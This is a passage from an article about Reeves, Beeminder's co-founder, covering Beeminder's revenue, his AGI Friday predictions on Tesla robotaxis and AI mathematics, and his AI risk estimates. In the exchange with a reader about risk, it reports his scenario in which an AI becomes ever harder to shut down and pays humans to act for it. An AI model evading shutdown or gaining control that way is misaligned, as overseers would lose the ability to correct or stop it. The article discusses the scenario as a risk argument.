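Another worry is that penalties crowd out the wish to do the thing for its own sake. Reeves had already rejected the usual reading of the Israeli daycare study, in which a fine for late pickups made parents come later. Beeminder's help pages describe a pledge as possibly "an appropriate price for taking a day off", and the parents seem to have treated the fine in much the same way. Unlike the parents, a Beeminder user whose pledge is too small to prevent a derailment faces a larger pledge the next time.

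The founders reply directly in a post on Beeminder's blog that users should ideally build habits that make the service unnecessary, and keep it as insurance in case they don't. They don't want to take deposits and refund them as rewards, since losing a deposit is the same penalty and most goals have no end date on which to return the money. None of this shows that penalties leave people's own motivation intact. The Philippine trial offers a little reassurance, because the contract group was still ahead six months after the contracts had ended, but so few people in that group had signed a contract that the result is weak evidence about the effect of the penalties.

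### The business

Beeminder also sells premium plans, but it has remained small. *Beeminder revenue* (2026), a page on the company-data site GetLatka, gives annual revenue of $459,800 as of November 2023 but cites no source. Reeves's profile on Indie Hackers, a site for people who run small online businesses, lists an undated figure of $34,562 a month, or about $415,000 a year, which roughly agrees. GetLatka's own estimate for October 2024 is more than twice as high, at $982,800, which is hard to reconcile with its report that staff had fallen from ten to five over the previous year.

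The founders were still developing the service in 2026. Beeminder (2026) announced connections to the gaming platform Steam, the board-game site BoardGameGeek and a puzzle site for the game of Go. In April it began letting users lower a pledge by several steps after one week. Previously, they had to wait a week for each step.

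## Writing about AGI: uncertainty, public predictions and their results

Reeves was discussing AI on Beeminder's forum before he started a newsletter about it. In a thread called *More fake AI podcasts about Beeminder*, he wrote that AGI would arrive eventually, and that some people, including experts, were confident it would happen by the end of the decade. "I'm confident that that confidence is misplaced but not confident that it's wrong," he added. He also thought AI might soon hit a wall, as it had after earlier bursts of excitement.

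To show how wide the range of outcomes was, Reeves pointed to *Five Worlds of AI*, a post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. It describes five futures: AI may fizzle out; civilisation may carry on in recognisable form, with AI making it better or worse; or AI may transform the world completely, which could turn out wonderfully or kill everyone. Reeves had written notes on the post the previous spring. He concluded that only someone unreasonably confident could put the chance of AI literally ending the world below 1%.

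By the spring of 2025, Reeves was writing AGI Friday. In April, Scott Alexander recommended it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and Reeves opened his post *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis* by welcoming "drastically more" readers. He later told one of them in an AGI Friday comment that his biggest goal was to encourage people to be humble enough to change their predictions as evidence comes in.

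### How sure to be about AGI

Reeves's position on timelines is hard to prove wrong. He told the same reader that AI might overtake humans at getting things done in the physical world in three years or in 30, and nothing that happens before the 2050s could refute that. But his claim is mainly about how sure anyone should be, and it rules out being nearly certain either way. He has also made narrower, testable predictions, some of which failed.

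He asks sceptics to do the same. In the April 2025 issue, he challenged anyone who thought he was falling for hype to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI wouldn't be able to do in two years. If they say "hold down a full-time remote job", Reeves more or less agrees with them, but he wants an earlier sign. He argued that anyone who can't think of one should admit that AGI within two years is possible.

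A sceptic can object that AI may pass many such tests without being close to AGI, as it did with chess. Reeves has conceded much of this. In June 2026, he wrote in AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* that he would once have considered an AI that answered an 80-year-old mathematical question to be AGI, and that he "turned out to be profoundly wrong". The challenge is still useful because a sceptic whose chosen test AI passes learns that they misjudged what it could do, whether or not AGI is near.

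Multiplying two probabilities illustrates the claim about the 1%. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of coming soon, and a 10% chance of ending the world if it does, puts the combined risk at 2%. To get below 1%, they would have to more than halve one of those numbers.

A reader who works on preserving people's brains after death gave the fullest argument for lower numbers. He wrote that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but AI models learn only what people train them on, and nobody has a reason to train that drive into them. He also expected energy, money, regulation, the limits of robots and competition from other AIs to keep AI's improvement gradual, so he thought people would have time to fix problems as they appeared.

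Reeves replied that slow progress could be dangerous too. People might hand the economy over to AI bit by bit. Shutting the AI down would get harder every year, and they might not notice when it became impossible. An AI without robots could pay humans to do its physical work. Adding up all the ways of losing control, he put the risk of disaster at "plausibly well above 10%" if AGI comes soon. If AGI is decades away, he thought safety research might catch up.

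Reeves's 10% figure is less well supported than his claim about the 1%. His scenarios show that a gradual disaster is conceivable, but not how likely it is, and his total includes ways of losing control that he says people can't yet imagine. "Disaster" may also cover outcomes short of the end of the world. But anyone who puts the risk below 1% has to estimate the same unknowns, and needs to be much more confident in the estimate.

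The reader did offer a prediction of the kind Reeves had asked for, though over a longer period. He was 90% confident that before 2032 no robot would match a trained human at perfusing a dead person's brain, a step in preserving it. Reeves was less sure but inclined to take his word for it, and asked for a less specialised example.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Reeves had been disputing Elon Musk's forecasts since January 2016, when Musk tweeted that in about two years a Tesla in New York would be able to drive itself to its owner in Los Angeles. Reeves promised to eat his hat if that happened. Reeves's own forecasts had also been too optimistic. In 2011 he predicted that by 2021 cars would drive themselves on freeways while the driver did something else. By April 2025 the closest the United States had was a Mercedes that could do this in slow daytime traffic on certain highways.

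The car industry grades self-driving by level. At level 2, a human must watch the road and be ready to take control. At level 3, the human can read a book but must take over quickly when the car signals. At level 4, nobody needs to be at the wheel, and the car stops safely when it cannot handle a situation. In April 2025, Reeves put Tesla at level 2 and Waymo, Google's sister company, at level 4.

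Musk had promised a robotaxi service in Austin that June with no human supervision. Reeves staked his credibility on the prediction that no level 4 service would launch there in June, July or August. He added that if Tesla ever reached level 4, it would be after adopting the things Musk had mocked Waymo for: radar, lidar (which measures distance with lasers), detailed maps made in advance, and staff who give guidance when a car's software can't resolve a situation. One reader pointed out that Tesla was talking about only 10 to 20 cars, and could still claim "victory" with such a "tiny start".

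The reader was right. Tesla launched the service on 22 June for invited fans, with the driver's seat empty but what Sherwood News called a chaperone in the front passenger seat. Even so, Hetzner (2025) reported in *Tesla’s robotaxi service launched last week* that bets on a successful launch were about to expire worthless on Polymarket, where people bet real money. Manifold is a similar site that mainly uses play money, and its users usually settle the questions they write. Manifold's *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?*, which required level 4 autonomy and no safety driver, resolved NO on 3 July.

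Reeves's own question on the site took much longer, and its answer depended on what "level 4" meant. He first called it *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?* and later changed the title to *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* The question would resolve YES only if Tesla opened the service to the public by 31 August 2025, let passengers choose their destination, and had no human driving from the driver's seat or remotely.

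Reeves hadn't anticipated a monitor in the passenger seat. He tentatively decided that the car's level of autonomy depended on whether the monitor had to watch the road with a finger on an emergency brake. If so, the car wasn't at level 4, even if the monitor never touched the brake. A car that would hit a child who ran into the road still needs supervision, even if no child runs out that summer.

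Tesla released too little information to settle this, so Reeves kept the question open past August to wait for more evidence. If the monitors were still there a year after the launch, the answer would be NO. He would also presume NO if Tesla still hadn't been open by 22 June 2026 about remote driving and how often humans had to intervene. The resolution depended heavily on Reeves's judgement, and he had publicly predicted the outcome, though he explained his reasoning in the comments and promised a fair resolution if his own bets gave him a conflict of interest.

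Reeves admitted in AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?* (January 2026) that he had expected the launch not to happen: "Then it did, so my credibility takes a hit there." A few cars had just begun carrying customers with no employee on board, but he suspected that this was closer to a controlled demonstration than a real service. He had also started to say that a year of general progress in AI might make up for the lack of lidar. In a comment on Manifold's *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?*, he listed his predictions by date and told readers to treat the argument about AI progress as "cope", because he hadn't thought of it in April 2025.

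He also considered whether he was holding Tesla to a stricter standard than Waymo. His defence was that Waymo publishes its safety data and has told California's regulators exactly how its remote staff help the cars. Tesla hadn't applied for the permits that require such disclosure. Its California service used a level 2 system with a licensed driver, according to a Tesla filing quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026).

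Reeves disclosed in the same issue that he knows very well Waymo's co-chief executive, who was a graduate student with him. He later added that he had at least three good friends at the company. He admits to a "huge pro-Waymo bias", though readers can check the argument about transparency without trusting his friends. When Waymo paused its freeway routes after a car mishandled a construction zone, he wrote in AGI Friday's *Copium Copitatus Omnia Copium* that he would have changed his mind more if the car had been a Tesla, because Waymo's record was already much better documented.

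### Changing his mind about Tesla

As of January 2026, the longest known distance driven in a Tesla without intervention was 13,000 miles. Waymo's cars went about a million miles between at-fault crashes. Reeves explained in a comment on AGI Friday that rare events are what matter, such as a ball rolling into the street with a child about to chase it, and that a single driver could easily go months without encountering one.

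That spring he rented a Tesla anyway and covered more than 2,300 miles without needing to take over. The trip "ruined me for ever driving a normal car again", he wrote in AGI Friday's *Call 'em Golems*, and in April he bought one. (He planned to cover it in stickers criticising Musk.)

In *Teslapologetics* (AGI Friday, May 2026), Reeves announced that he had changed his mind. Details had just come out about all 17 incidents in roughly two million miles of robotaxi driving in Austin.

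| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the robotaxi while it was stopped | 6 |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind as it crept forward | 1 |
| At walking speed, it hit a pole, a kerb and a tow truck | 3 |
| At 6 to 27 mph, it hit a trailer hitch, a chain, a reversing car, a pothole and a dog | 5 |
| A remote operator drove it into a fence or a barrier | 2 |

Reeves blamed the robotaxis for five or six of these crashes, depending on whether the one involving a pothole counts. That is one crash every 330,000 to 400,000 miles. He seems to have left out the two crashes caused by remote operators, which would make it one every 250,000 to 290,000 miles. Both rates are far worse than Waymo's but within his range for human drivers, who cause a crash every 100,000 to 500,000 miles, depending on how one counts. He thought there was too little data to be sure. For much of that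 distance, the robotaxis also had employees in the passenger seat who may have prevented some crashes.

One of his suspicions was that Tesla was secretly supervising the cars remotely. He admitted on Manifold that this theory had been weakened by a video of a robotaxi struggling through a construction zone without obvious remote help. He then found a letter from Tesla to Senator Edward Markey. If Tesla told the senator the truth, nobody was watching the cars remotely in real time, though an operator could take over a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

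He now believed that Tesla's self-driving was effectively between levels 3 and 4, and that he could safely take his eyes off the road for as long as the car let him. Legally it was still level 2, so the driver had to pay attention and was responsible for whatever the car did. He set several conditions:

- The car must date from mid-2023 or later and run version 14 or later of the software.
- It should stay in its slowest driving mode, the only one that obeys speed limits.
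- It should be daytime, in good weather.
- The driver must stay awake and look up whenever the car speeds up, slows down or turns.

The incident count supports this only indirectly, because it comes from a company fleet in one city and Reeves was drawing conclusions about privately owned cars. He also relied on Tesla enthusiasts who post the software's worst mistakes online. He was almost sure they had recorded no injury caused by the recent versions in many millions of miles, but he called this evidence "extremely biased" and asked readers to argue with him, since they might save his life.

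The case for YES on Manifold remained weak after he changed his mind. Traders had put the chance at 11% in April. He had written that a YES would require, among other things, the service to grow exponentially with much the same hardware and software as in August 2025. Musk had forecast in July 2025 that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to about half the US population by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) appeared on 10 June, twelve days before Reeves's deadline. That summer Musk was telling investors that safety was the limiting factor in the expansion, according to *More On Robotaxis* (2026) on DSHR's Blog.

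On this evidence, Reeves was right that Tesla would not launch a level 4 service in the summer of 2025, but wrong that it would probably launch nothing. His prediction about lidar looks doubtful, since he now thinks Tesla has come close to level 4 without it. Waymo's head of onboard software still maintains in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying cars safely at scale takes more than better AI, though Waymo has an interest in that being true.

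### Mathematics

Reeves kept a private set of geometry puzzles for testing AI, and in April 2025 he reported that OpenAI's o4-mini-high could solve them all. He thought this was a big deal. Six months earlier, failures on such puzzles had seemed central to the case that AGI was far off, because they suggested that AI had no coherent model of even a few shapes on a piece of paper.

In May he predicted that AI would soon beat him at all mathematics. By December he thought it had, as he wrote in AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*. He opened a Manifold question on whether anyone could find a problem that he could solve but none of the leading models could. He initially estimated a 67% chance that no such problem would turn up.

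One puzzle came close. A swimmer in a round lake wants to reach the shore before a man who can run along the bank but can't enter the water. Near the centre she can circle faster than he can run round the lake, so she can get directly opposite him and then head straight for the nearest bank. This works if she swims at more than about 24% of his running speed. This looks like the best she can do, and all three leading models gave that answer. But if she leaves her small circle at a tangent, she can escape at about 22%. The models found the improvement once someone told them it existed. Reeves admitted he would have needed the same hint.

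In January 2026 Reeves was still "agonizing" over how to resolve the question. He had a proof of a theorem about digit sums that arguably needed his participation, even though AI had supplied every insight. He wrote that the answer was "pretty much yes", but that he might survive on a technicality.

He forecast more broadly that AI would beat humans at any task with clear enough criteria for success, including all of mathematics. He expected genuine cases of AI solving open research problems within a couple of years, but they came much sooner. In April 2026 he reported that GPT-5.4 had solved an open problem with a proof he considered as elegant as possible. In May an OpenAI model settled a famous problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

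Erdős had conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1. The model's proof showed that it could grow as fast as *n* raised to some such power, and a human mathematician then showed that the exponent could be 1.014. Reeves predicted that the proof would hold up, and it did.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, was less impressed. He quoted the computer scientist Cal Newport and others, who argued that mathematicians had been too focused on proving the conjecture, while the AI kept applying known techniques to look for a counterexample. On this view, AI has an advantage in certain kinds of problems but isn't about to overtake mathematicians in general. Reeves asked whether Marcus would concede if AI solved a problem in another field of mathematics, which it soon did. Platformer's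 *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* mentions that AI can now disprove 87-year-old conjectures, which fits the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. That result was also a counterexample, unlike the proof in April.

AI hasn't mastered all of mathematics, but the forecast has held up much better than the doubts about it. The implications for AGI are less clear. Reeves wrote in April 2026 that people who say mathematics "doesn't count" may not be entirely wrong, since chess and Go turned out not to count either. He only wanted it on record that this had been far from obvious beforehand.

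### Reeves's views in June 2026

By June 2026, Reeves thought AGI within five years was unlikely but possible, and that it could easily take more than ten. He was still betting against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of 2029, though he no longer thought it idiotic, as he had throughout graduate school. Marcus had endorsed an earlier estimate of five to ten years by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Reeves was amused that its upper end was sooner than his own.

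Reeves was annoyed by people who claimed that AGI had already arrived. He wrote that AGI would turn everyone's life upside down, and that this hadn't happened. Office work was being automated more slowly than he had expected, especially compared with programming and mathematics. He predicted that, for at least the next year, most employers would keep people working 40 hours a week and expect them to get more done with AI.

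He has been less definite about policy. The reader who worked on brain preservation thought an American pause in AI development would do harm, while Reeves treated pauses and limits on computing power as questions they still had to debate. He did want extinction to be an acceptable subject for political debate, so that governments would be ready to "pull the plug" if a serious warning came. After two attacks on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, Reeves condemned political violence as immoral and useless.

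He thinks it is too early to worry about the welfare of AI systems, but he rejects the writer Ted Chiang's view that nothing like current AI could conceivably be conscious.

In June he visited the headquarters of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and met several Beeminder users. One had a commitment contract to leave the office at 5pm on a set number of days a week. Reeves called this his contribution to slowing down the race to superintelligence.
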